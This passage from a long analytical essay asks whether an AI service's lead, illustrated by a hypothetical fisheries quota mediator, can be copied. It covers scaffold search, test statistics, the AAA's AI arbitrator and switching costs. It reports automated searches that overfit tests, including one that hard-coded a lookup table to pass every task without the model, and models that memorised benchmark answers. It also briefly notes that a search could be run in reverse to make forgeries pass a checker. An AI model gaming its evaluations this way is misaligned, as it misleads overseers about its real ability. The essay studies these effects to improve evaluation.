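1. The developer chooses a base model, which stays the same throughout, a few ordinary scaffolds to start from, and a set of test cases with trusted answers.
2. The base model attempts the cases in each scaffold. Software saves the scaffold's code, its scores and its traces, which are full records of what the model read, wrote and did.
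3. A coding agent, called the proposer, looks through these files for the causes of failures and writes new scaffolds.
4. The base model attempts the cases in the new scaffolds, software saves the results, and the proposer starts another round.
5. After a fixed number of rounds the developer keeps the best version and, ideally, tests it on cases that played no part in the search.

A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. On three classification tasks, including predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the winning scaffold got 48.6% right, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people.

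The traces mattered most. When the proposer was given only code and scores, its median scaffold scored 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the failures raised that only to 34.9%, but with the traces it reached 50.0%. A competitor who knows only the mediator's test scores therefore has little useful information, while the owner of the cases can produce new traces at any time.

The owner can also repeat the search for each new base model. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) did this for MiniMax M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams with good tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without them need weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and would like its customers to switch quickly, but a customer gives a similar account. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful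 agents*, say that the video-editing company Descript gets results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change.

A leaked prompt gives a competitor none of this. It may include a rule that the mediator should never propose quotas that carry over to the next year, but not which disputes led to the rule or whether a different model would need it. The competitor also can't just look up the best scaffold. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared fixed scaffolds on 12 model-problem pairs. None was significantly better than a simple baseline overall, and the best one varied from pair to pair.

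### What 195 cases achieved

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked how much a strong model can help a weaker one by writing its scaffold. They used four benchmarks about what people know, want and believe about one another, which a mediator must also track. Each builder model received 195 of the 3,900 questions (5%) with answers, and tested its drafts on them a median of five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on all 3,900.

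Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini had an average accuracy of 0.488. Scaffolds from 57 runs with different builders raised the mean to 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and every run beat the baseline. The best of these scaffolds, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912, while one designed by people reached 0.939. The final test apparently included the 195 questions the builders had seen, but that could explain at most 0.026 of the 0.275 gain.

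Much of the gain disappeared with a stronger model. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 0.761 and gained only 0.110 on average, nearly all of it on BigToM, the most formulaic of the four benchmarks. Five builders each wrote scaffolds for this model on all four benchmarks. In nine of the 20 combinations, the model did worse with the scaffold than without it, mostly where it had already done well and the added rules interfered. The mediator's company rents the best model it can get, so its test cases may be most useful for finding instructions to delete.

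BigToM also shows why the average gain may not carry over to fisheries. Its questions follow such regular patterns that ordinary code in the scaffolds answered about 94% of them without calling the model. On MuMA-ToM, which involves several people with social goals, code could answer only about 36%. Quota talks are surely closer to MuMA-ToM than to BigToM.

Since 195 cases were enough, the company's sixty disputes may be very useful, but a competitor doesn't need thousands either. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Anyone can write fifty imaginary fishing disputes in a week, but getting answers that experienced negotiators would stand behind takes longer, and real failures come only from real users.

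### How many cases does a comparison need?

Let the old and the new mediator both succeed in about 70% of disputes. The company tests the old version on 100 disputes and the new one on a different 100. Even if the two are equally good, one may get an easier batch. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, the company can treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points. With 1,000 disputes for each version, the threshold falls to 4 points.

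The test is less sensitive than these thresholds suggest. If the new version is 13 points better, the measured difference will fall below 13 about half the time, and the company will miss the improvement. To be noticed 80% of the time, a true improvement has to be about 18 points with 100 disputes each, or 6 points with 1,000.

Testing both versions on the same disputes does better, because neither can get an easier batch. The only disputes that count are those where one version succeeds and the other fails. If these make up a share *d* of *n* disputes, the threshold is roughly

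1.96 × √(*d*/*n*).

Two versions of the same mediator will usually agree on most disputes. The last column of the table assumes they differ on one in ten.

| Disputes per version | Threshold, different disputes | Threshold, same disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 2 points |

One in ten of the company's sixty disputes is six, and all six would have to favour the new version before the company could be confident it was better. A competitor with 1,000 well-graded disputes could find many small improvements that the company would never notice, and these add up. Qian and colleagues compared results on the same questions and did not have this difficulty, because their best scaffold corrected 1,717 of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong answers and made only 105 right ones wrong.

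### Tuning uses up the test

The 95% standard is meant for one comparison, but a search makes dozens. If sixty mediators all had exactly a 70% chance of success on every dispute, the luckiest would still score about 80% on a set of 100. A developer who picked that one would overestimate its success rate by about 10 points. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that keep any change that raises the score. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh cases by 13 to 20 points with 16 test cases, and by far less with 256.

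A proposer can also fit the scaffold to peculiarities of the test. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out how much of a search's gain comes from this. They took the original scaffold, *H*₀, and the one the search produced, *H*₁, and made a variant of each. *H*₀⁺ is the original with as much computing time as the new one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. *H*₁⁻ is the new scaffold without the tricks that work only on this test. The gain then splits into three parts:

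*S*(*H*₁) − *S*(*H*₀) = [*S*(*H*₁) − *S*(*H*₁⁻)] + [*S*(*H*₀⁺) − *S*(*H*₀)] + [*S*(*H*₁⁻) − *S*(*H*₀⁺)].

The measured gain consists of overfitting, extra computing, and a remainder that is at most the real improvement that could have occurred. In the 21 experiments with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computing for 14%. One search was supposed to help a very small model find and move objects in a simulated household. It produced a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are. The program solved every task in the search set without calling the model.

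Results varied a lot by task. On SWE-bench Verified's bug reports, removing the tricks left most of the gain. But in five of the experiments, two of them on SWE-bench, the new scaffold did worse than the original on tasks not used in the search. The researchers had found no tricks in either of those SWE-bench scaffolds, so a code audit can miss overfitting.

Qian and colleagues found much less overfitting. Scores on the 195 questions were only 0.021 higher on average than scores on the full set, perhaps because their builders tested so few drafts. Qian and colleagues also drew both sets from the same benchmarks and regarded finding a benchmark's patterns as part of the builder's skill, whereas Ding and colleagues would count some of those patterns as overfitting. For the mediator, the choice of definition depends on whether next autumn's dispute resembles the sixty old ones. A rule that fits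 all sixty would be useless if the stock had moved into another state's waters.

The usual precaution is to divide the cases. *StarHarness* (2026) shows its proposer one group, uses a second, hidden group to choose among versions, and saves a third for the final test. Dividing sixty disputes equally this way leaves twenty in each group, so one dispute changes a group's score by five percentage points. Lee and colleagues did not divide the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, because a smaller search set would have made the search much weaker. Instead, they checked the winning scaffold for copied answers.

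### SWE-bench Verified

A test also becomes less useful once it is published, because models may train on it. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and the company had kept 500. A model has to repair a program without seeing the tests used to check the repair. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

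The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. Since the audit covered only problems that o3 did not reliably solve, the rate for the whole collection is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the collection's 500 problems.

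OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or of the original programmers' repairs. For one problem, Google's model reproduced both from the identification number alone. Memorised repairs help most with the faulty problems, because they contain the function name that the test unfairly requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

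OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company then audited that test too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If a leading AI company and dozens of engineers can't easily produce a reliable test of bug repairs, a competitor will not quickly produce one for quota disputes. The mediator's company should also consider that some of its own sixty answers may be wrong.

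A private test set is safer, but using it still exposes it. The company rents its base model, so each test sends a dispute to the model's developer. The company can keep the trusted settlements to itself if it does its own grading, but not if it asks a rented model to grade. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the disputes, and the company can avoid sending them at all by testing with a downloaded model. Test data can also leak through the scaffold. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 57 scaffolds contained worked examples for the model to imitate. If a company takes such examples from its test set, a leaked prompt reveals them.

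Even a secret test set becomes less informative as the mediator improves. Once the mediator handles 58 of the sixty disputes, only two are left to show further progress. Anthropic suggests keeping the cases a system already handles to check that new versions haven't lost an old ability. To measure progress, the company needs new cases, which its clients' complaints supply. Descript also builds its tests from real projects and uses signs of users' dissatisfaction to guide development. Evaluation data is therefore like the water in Dierickx and Cool's bathtub, because its value drains away over time and a company with clients can keep replenishing it.

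(Choosing cases cleverly makes the search cheaper. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a search that spent only 7% of the usual testing budget on text classification did almost as well as a full one. However, the method selects from cases the developer already has, so it saves the owner money without giving a newcomer any cases.)

### What counts as a right answer?

Anthropic defines a good test case as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Most bug repairs can meet that standard, but many quota proposals can't, because one retired negotiator may see a surrender where another sees a sensible compromise. The company can choose among several kinds of answer, each with a weakness.

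| Basis for the right answer | When the company knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The settlement the parties signed | When they sign | They may have missed a better one |
| A panel of negotiators | After some weeks | The panel may disagree, or share old habits |
| Whether the agreement lasted | After years | An election or a stock collapse may have ended it |
| A role-play with assigned values | Immediately | Real delegations hide their values, or are unsure of them |

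Role-play comes closest to a bug repair, because software can score the result. Suppose each percentage point of the catch is worth one point to both Norway and Iceland, and winter access to Iceland's waters adds six points for Norway and subtracts two for Iceland. If Norway gives Iceland four percentage points of the catch in exchange for access, both end up two points better off. Software can lower the score of a mediator that never proposes a swap, because it has missed a deal both sides prefer.

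Any price between 2% and 6% leaves both Norway and Iceland better off. The assigned values don't determine whether 3% or 5% would be fairer, which is what the two countries will argue about. It is much easier for software to test whether a mediator finds the available gains than whether it divides them well.

The choice of answer matters more in an automated search, which needs thousands of verdicts within hours, before anyone can know which agreements will last. If the company rewards proposals that a panel would sign today, the search may find a mediator that is good at vague wording, which delegations sign and later fight over.

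Verification questions usually have a right answer, but often only the skipper knows whether a logbook is accurate. Old inspection files identify only the cheats whom inspectors caught. A system tested on these files gets credit for catching the same tricks and loses points for flagging a forgery that the inspectors missed. The files may also belong to a state that will not release them. The company could instead pay retired skippers to forge logbooks and mix these with logbooks it has carefully checked, so that it knows which ones are accurate.

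The planted forgeries need closer guarding than the quota disputes. A thief can use the disputes to build a better mediator, which shortens the company's lead over other providers. If the thief takes the forgeries and the system that grades them, they can also run the same search in reverse to find forged logbooks that pass, so keeping the forgeries secret protects the lead over harmful uses as well.

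Measuring rare failures takes far more test cases than measuring average quality. If the mediator leaks no secrets in sixty test negotiations, its true leak rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. In general, *n* clean tests rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so showing that leaks occur less than once in 1,000 negotiations takes about 3,000 clean tests. The company can produce test cases cheaply by giving one delegation an invented secret and searching for it in what the others receive, although a hint is harder to find than a quotation.

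### Who should hold the tests?

The delegations have good reason to ask for the tests, because the company itself chose the disputes, hired the graders and reported that its mediator scored 90% and favours nobody. One check of neutrality is to run every dispute twice, swapping two states' names the second time. If the mediator is neutral between them, the shares it proposes should depend on each state's circumstances, not its name. Any delegation with the disputes could run this check itself.

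However, five delegations will not keep sixty disputes secret for long. A competitor would get them, and they might end up in the next base model's training data. A delegation could also shape its claims to suit the grading. If the company keeps the disputes to itself, it can still use them for development, but it can't use them to prove anything to a suspicious minister.

A third party that all sides accept, such as a university institute, could hold a separate test set. Each delegation would contribute some disputes and approve the grading rules, without seeing the others' disputes. Before the first test, the institute would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a dispute. It would then test each version of the mediator and report the overall score and the result of swapping the names. Every year it would replace some disputes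 and publish the old ones, so that anyone could check the grading.

Publishing old disputes also helps expose tuning, as the mix of published and private cases did in Wu and colleagues' medical test. If a mediator does much better on the published disputes than on the secret ones, the institute has good reason to suspect that someone tuned it to the published ones.

The institute should report totals and keep the traces private. A total out of 100 contains less than seven bits of information, and Lee and colleagues' proposer achieved little with scores alone. The institute should also limit how often a company may submit, because with sixty submissions the company could again pick the version that scored best by luck. Under these limits, the company can hardly use the institute's disputes to improve its mediator, so it still needs its own private set for that. The institute can test competitors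 on the same terms, so its set gives a provider a lead only by showing that the provider's mediator is better.

The institute and the company still can't avoid relying on trust. If the institute sends its disputes to the company's servers, the company can record them. If the company sends its scaffold to the institute, an employee there can leak it. If the scaffold uses a rented model, the model's developer also sees the disputes and the prompts. The institute can avoid that by running everything on its own computers with a downloaded model, but the result then holds only for that model. It would not apply to the mediator in the autumn talks if the company uses a rented model there.

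## Can user trust and institutional integration be copied, bought or hurried?

Even with a good score from an independent institute, the quota mediator is of little use unless the delegations tell it their secrets and the ministries can act on its proposals. That takes both trust and institutional integration, and either can exist without the other. Iceland's delegation might trust the mediator while its ministry has no authority to accept the proposals. Or a treaty might oblige all five states to use the mediator even though none of them would tell it the truth.

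Dierickx and Cool would count user trust and institutional integration among the assets a firm has to build up over time. An AI system for construction disputes shows how this works for an institution that had a century's head start.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to have a neutral person decide their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, administers such cases and appoints arbitrators. In November 2025, it and its international division, the ICDR, introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses or hearing. Both parties have to opt in (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

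The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its page for users, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree.
2. The claimant submits evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, with ten business days for each step. The AI system summarises the claims, evidence and law, and the parties can correct the summaries.
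3. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA replaces that person.
4. The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award. Only the human arbitrator sees these, and may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.
5. The human arbitrator signs the award. The winner can then ask a court to enter judgment on it.

The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The system also uses a library of legal prompts. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, helped build it, and the base models come from OpenAI, according to an excerpt from The Verge in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

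### Half a million cases and one case

Bridget McCormack, then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), said in a February 2026 interview with The Verge, *The surprising case for AI judges*, that the AAA had recently administered over half a million cases a year. Its AI arbitrator had one case at the time. It had still not issued an award by March, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review of the service by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The AAA's page for users lists five prizes and a nomination for the AI arbitrator, but not how many disputes it has decided.

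The comparison with half a million is unfair, because few of those cases are two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on paper. Quinn Emanuel also blames the need for both parties to agree. If each side would accept the AI arbitrator in one dispute out of five, and their choices were independent, both would accept in only one out of 25. The real figure could be lower, since a builder who owes money often gains from delay and has no reason to choose a faster procedure.

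Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing to the AI arbitrator when they sign their contract, before either knows who will want a quick decision. But a contract signed in 2026 may not lead to a dispute until 2028. Many existing contracts name the AAA, though this does not commit the parties to its AI arbitrator. If the respondent declines, the AAA refunds the fee and the dispute goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.

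The low uptake also makes the advertised savings hard to assess. The AAA claims that the AI arbitrator makes cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA has also told lawyers a typical case will take 30 to 45 days rather than 60 to 75, which would be 40–50% faster. Neither figure can be based on completed cases, since there was no award by March. If the parties use all the time allowed, the steps from the response to the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, even without the time for correcting summaries. The forecast therefore holds only if the parties finish early or the count starts later.

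Companies that trusted the AAA to run their arbitrations evidently did not rush to trust its software. McCormack's theory of how they might come to trust it draws on research on courts, which has found that people are more likely to accept a decision against them if they feel heard and understand the reasons. The AI arbitrator's summaries are meant to help by letting each party check that the system has summarised its case correctly. If McCormack is right, a competitor can copy part of what creates trust by offering the same check.

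Familiarity may also increase trust. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), based on a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The title implies that experience produces the trust, but trust may equally lead people to use AI, and the AAA has a product to sell.

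In March 2026 the AAA also began to offer the AI arbitrator's analysis without the arbitration, through a Resolution Simulator for construction and commercial disputes (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party can upload its own documents and get a non-binding simulated decision without the other side's agreement or a human arbitrator's signature. The AAA hopes that people who try the simulator will become more willing to use the AI arbitrator in a real dispute. A competitor could match the simulator much more easily than the AI arbitrator, because a bad simulated decision doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

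### Will courts enforce the award?

A losing party may object that it agreed to a human arbitrator's judgement but got a machine's. The AAA's wording gives this objection some support. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI arbitrator making "a preliminary decision", but the AAA promises on its page for users that the tool does not decide cases on its own. These statements are compatible if the human arbitrator really reconsiders the draft, but harder to reconcile if arbitrators routinely sign what they receive. The parties cannot check which happens because they never see the draft.

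American courts may not review arbitration awards very closely. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets them overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubted that one invented citation would be enough. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State thought an award questionable if no human had signed off on it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case on the issue, a man alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024, before the AAA had its own tool. A federal court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without deciding whether such use of AI would be grounds for overturning an award.

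A court in Quebec annulled an award on 22 April 2026. The sole arbitrator had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court considered whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose, as Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Parties who opt in to the AAA's service choose a procedure that includes AI, so they would have less reason to complain, provided the human arbitrator catches any invented citations.

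Enforcing awards abroad adds further uncertainty. Under the New York Convention, a treaty by which states enforce foreign awards, a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy. The treaty also refers to awards "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump expects the human signature to reduce the risk of a challenge but not remove it. The EU's AI Act adds obligations because it classes AI systems that help apply the law to the facts in such disputes as high-risk.

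Human reviewers must also catch faults that are harder to spot than a false citation. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er warned that the arbitral awards used to train such a system contain the habits and biases of past arbitrators. The system may also give too little weight to a new legal argument, and a reviewer from the same profession may not notice.

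California could go furthest in restricting AI arbitrators. One version of a bill, SB 574, quoted in the Daily Journal, barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The Daily Journal thought this would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable. The AAA opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators amended it but kept a ban on delegating decisions, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. They approved it on 1 September 2026, and Internet For Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026) described it as awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether using an AI draft that the arbitrator may rewrite counts as delegation. Horton thought that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with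 federal law.

These objections affect every provider. If an American appeals court upholds an award that the AAA's AI arbitrator drafted, other institutions can also rely on that precedent without having paid for the lawsuit, even if the AAA keeps its software secret.

### What a competitor could rebuild

JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, offered AI transcription in February 2026 but no AI arbitrator. The AAA was the first major institution to use AI to draft awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025); others had only issued guidelines. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two construction lawyers, wrote in Law360 (2025) that they expected other institutions to imitate the AAA. The table lists what an imitator would need.

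| Part of the AI arbitrator | Can a competitor get it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Yes, by renting them |
| Prompts, summaries and drafting software | Yes, by building its own |
| More than 1,500 construction awards | Partly, if it has an archive of its own |
| Published rules | Yes, by writing similar ones |
| Human arbitrators | Yes; an arbitrator can serve several institutions |
| Courts' power to enforce the award | Yes, if the parties agree to its arbitration |
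| Contracts that already name the AAA | No, unless both parties change them |
| A century's reputation | No; it has to build one |

A new firm can produce an award that a court will enforce, just as the AAA can, if it hires a qualified arbitrator and gets both parties' written consent. But it lacks contracts that send disputes to it and a reason for parties to choose it. JAMS has both, so the AAA's reputation protects the AAA much better from a software company than from JAMS.

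Two of the lawyers quoted by Alvarez & Marsal (2026) called the AAA the first major institution to put its "rules and reputation" behind such a system. That reputation does not depend on one person or one piece of software. McCormack, the AAA's chief executive, was the public face of the AI arbitrator, and Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reports that she was to leave on 2 October 2026. The contracts that name the AAA stay in force without her, and they would also survive a change of base model, which most users would probably never notice. If users trust the institution itself, the lead belongs to the AAA, and OpenAI and QuantumBlack have little control over it.

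### Community Notes with and without the community

The social network X offers a test of what happens when a company copies the software but not its users. Community Notes lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes the ranking algorithm, which is designed to favour notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

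*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is a general average, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. If only left-leaning users praise a note, that term accounts for most of the praise and *i*ₙ stays low. If both sides praise it, *i*ₙ rises. Under X's standard rule, the note becomes public once *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

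The software estimates a user's leaning, *f*ᵤ, from that person's past ratings, so it can infer little about someone who has never rated anything. A platform that copies the formula therefore starts without knowing which of its volunteers usually disagree.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a programme similar to X's, and in March it said it would start from X's algorithm. X also publishes its notes and ratings for anyone to download, with code names in place of users' names. These ratings could help Meta test its software, but Meta couldn't match the code names to Facebook accounts or make X's volunteers rate posts on Facebook. It therefore had to recruit its own volunteers, and about 200,000 people had signed up by March.

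Copying saved time. X, then called Twitter, began its pilot in January 2021 and made notes visible to all its American users 21 months later, in October 2022. Meta began publishing notes in April 2025, three months after announcing its programme. The output of Meta's volunteers was less impressive. Meta executive Guy Rosen gave figures in September 2025, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, had counted X's notes up to March of that year.

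| | X, January 2021 to March 2025 | Meta, first five months or so |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | about 1.76 million | about 15,000 |
| Average per month | about 35,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share shown to the public | under 10% | 6% |
| Notes shown to the public | under 176,000 | about 900 |

Meta's volunteers wrote less than a tenth as many notes a month as X's, although Facebook has far more users. On both platforms, only a small share of the notes passed the test. We would expect these results if Meta had copied X's algorithm but not its community. But Meta's programme was new and limited to the United States, while X's figures cover four years and many countries. Facebook posts are also often private, which leaves less to correct. A lack of volunteers can therefore explain only part of the gap, and the figures don't show how much.

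A company can own a programme that relies on volunteers, as X does, but the volunteers can still stop taking part. NBC News reported in June 2025 that the number of notes submitted to X each month had roughly halved since January. The ranking algorithm was public throughout, and no competitor had taken the volunteers away.

### Seven years to adopt a published method

NET-VISA, a method for detecting earthquakes and explosions, took years to come into use even though nobody withheld it. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. At its data centre in Vienna, software groups signals from different stations into events and estimates where each one happened. Analysts then correct the list of events before it goes to the member states.

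Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth presented a better way of grouping the signals at a conference in December 2010. NET-VISA uses Bayes' rule to find the set of events that best explains what the stations recorded:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events).

The method treats both what a station records and what it fails to record as evidence. If a sensitive station near a supposed explosion recorded nothing, the explosion is less likely to have happened. In the researchers' tests, the method missed fewer events than the existing software and found some that the analysts had missed.

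A fuller description of NET-VISA appeared in a seismological journal in 2013. Analysts in Vienna began using it in their regular work in January 2018, just over seven years after the conference paper and almost five after the journal article. At first they used it to look for events the older software had missed. Staff of the data centre and the original researchers recount the work in *NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2020).

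The organisation had supplied data for the research and worked with the researchers, but it still needed those seven years to connect the method to a system that runs day and night, compare the two lists of events over long periods, and teach analysts when to trust the new one. A better average score was not enough, because a false event wastes an analyst's morning and a missed one could be a nuclear test.

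This is only one case, and an unusually demanding one. Seven years is an upper limit on the delay from integration alone, because some of that time also went into improving the method. Still, reading the paper in 2010 would not have got a competitor's software into the Vienna data centre any sooner. The delay reduced the lead over harmful uses without slowing those uses, since a state planning a secret test did not have to wait for anyone's approval.

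### What it costs to switch

Once an organisation has integrated a system, it may keep it even when a better one exists. Let *g* be what it would gain each year from switching, *T* the number of years it expects to use the new system, and *K* the one-off cost of the change. Ignoring interest, it should switch only if

*gT* > *K*.

Suppose a better mediator would gain the five fishing states a combined €50,000 a year, or €250,000 over a five-year contract. Reconnecting their vessel-tracking systems would cost €150,000, and amending the treaty clause and retraining officials would cost another €260,000. Switching would therefore cost €410,000, which is more than they would gain, so they keep the old mediator.

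AI coding agents can write much of the connecting software, and common standards reduce how much is needed. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later supported it. A tool that follows it can connect to many models without separate code for each. If coding agents and standards cut the cost of reconnection from €150,000 to €5,000, the states would still have to spend €265,000 to gain €250,000. They would therefore stay with their current mediator, though a slightly better alternative would persuade them to switch.

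Common standards can make even legal arrangements easier to change, though software can't amend a treaty. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes the Legal Context Protocol, an AAA-supported open standard for purchases made by AI agents. The protocol creates a fingerprint of the terms, attaches it to the payment, and lets the parties name the procedure they want for disputes. The AAA presumably hopes many parties will choose it, but the same field can name a competitor, and software can quickly change that choice for the next million purchases.

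Some evidence from the telephone industry suggests that removing a switching cost can lower prices. Until 1993, an American business that changed its long-distance company had to give up its freephone number, which it might have printed on its lorries. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T and MCI lowered their prices after regulators let businesses keep their numbers. The inconvenience of switching had apparently helped keep prices high.

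The five states can keep the mediator's lead from locking them in by requiring it to use open data formats and by writing "a mediator appointed by the parties" into the treaty instead of the company's name. Both terms are easy to include when the states draft the treaty but much harder to add later.

### Buying trust and losing it

A company can gain users quickly by buying another company that has them. In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with some 450 million users, most of whom stayed. In January 2021 a change to WhatsApp's privacy terms alarmed many users, and its competitor Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. But WhatsApp remained by far the larger service. People may keep using a messaging service they no longer trust because everyone they know is on it, so the network Facebook bought could keep its users even after losing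 their trust.

Buying a company can also disrupt its ties with other companies. SpaceX got Cursor's users when it bought the code editor, but OpenAI then announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. Sometimes an organisation that people already trust brings in the technology instead. Doximity already had a network of doctors when it acquired Pathway's medical data, and the AAA already had a reputation when it hired QuantumBlack. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that it is easier for a trusted organisation to add technology than for a technology company to gain trust.

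Neutrality is especially hard to sell. If Norway's largest fishing company bought the firm behind the quota mediator, the contract might transfer without anyone's signature, and the staff, software and treaty clause could all stay the same. But Iceland's delegation would probably stop telling the mediator its real minimum that same day. A university or an international organisation would be a safer buyer, because the delegations would have less to fear from its interests.

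The National Arbitration Forum, then the leading American administrator of arbitrations over credit-card debts, showed how quickly an arbitration institution can lose trust. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued it for allegedly hiding financial ties to the debt-collection industry, and within a week it agreed to stop taking new consumer cases. It kept deciding other disputes, such as those over internet domain names, so it lost only the work where its neutrality was in doubt.

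Many consumer contracts still named the Forum, and American courts disagreed about what to do with them. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), a federal appeals court allowed a judge to appoint a substitute arbitrator. In *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), another had refused to allow one because the parties had agreed only to the Forum. When a court refused a substitute, the agreement to arbitrate failed, even though other institutions were ready to hear the dispute.

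## How long can a specialised system stay ahead while general models improve?

The company behind the quota mediator could lose its lead even if it kept its clients, its contracts and all its secrets. Suppose it has spent years recording which treaty clauses failed and why, and nobody has copied its notes. Then a developer releases a base model that can infer from forty years of public fisheries reports that carrying quotas over from one year to the next causes trouble. A competitor using that model would no longer need the company's notes.

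A provider can therefore lose a lead because competitors copy part of its system or because a better base model makes that part unnecessary. In the notation used for scaffolds, let

*a*(*M*) = *S*(*M*, *H*) − *S*(*M*, *G*)

be what the company's scaffold *H* adds to model *M*, compared with an ordinary scaffold *G*. Copying gives the competitor *H* and leaves *a*(*M*) as it was. When a better model *M*′ makes the scaffold unnecessary, the company still has *H* to itself, but *a*(*M*′) is close to zero. The company can rent *M*′ too, so its own mediator may well improve, only by less than the competitor's.

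Secrecy, copyright and contracts make a specialised system harder to copy, but they don't stop general models from overtaking it. For example, general models with web search outscored UpToDate on clinicians' questions even though UpToDate still owned its reference work.

### Nine days at the top of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation bases its official scores on puzzles it keeps secret, and its records show how long a good scaffold stayed ahead.

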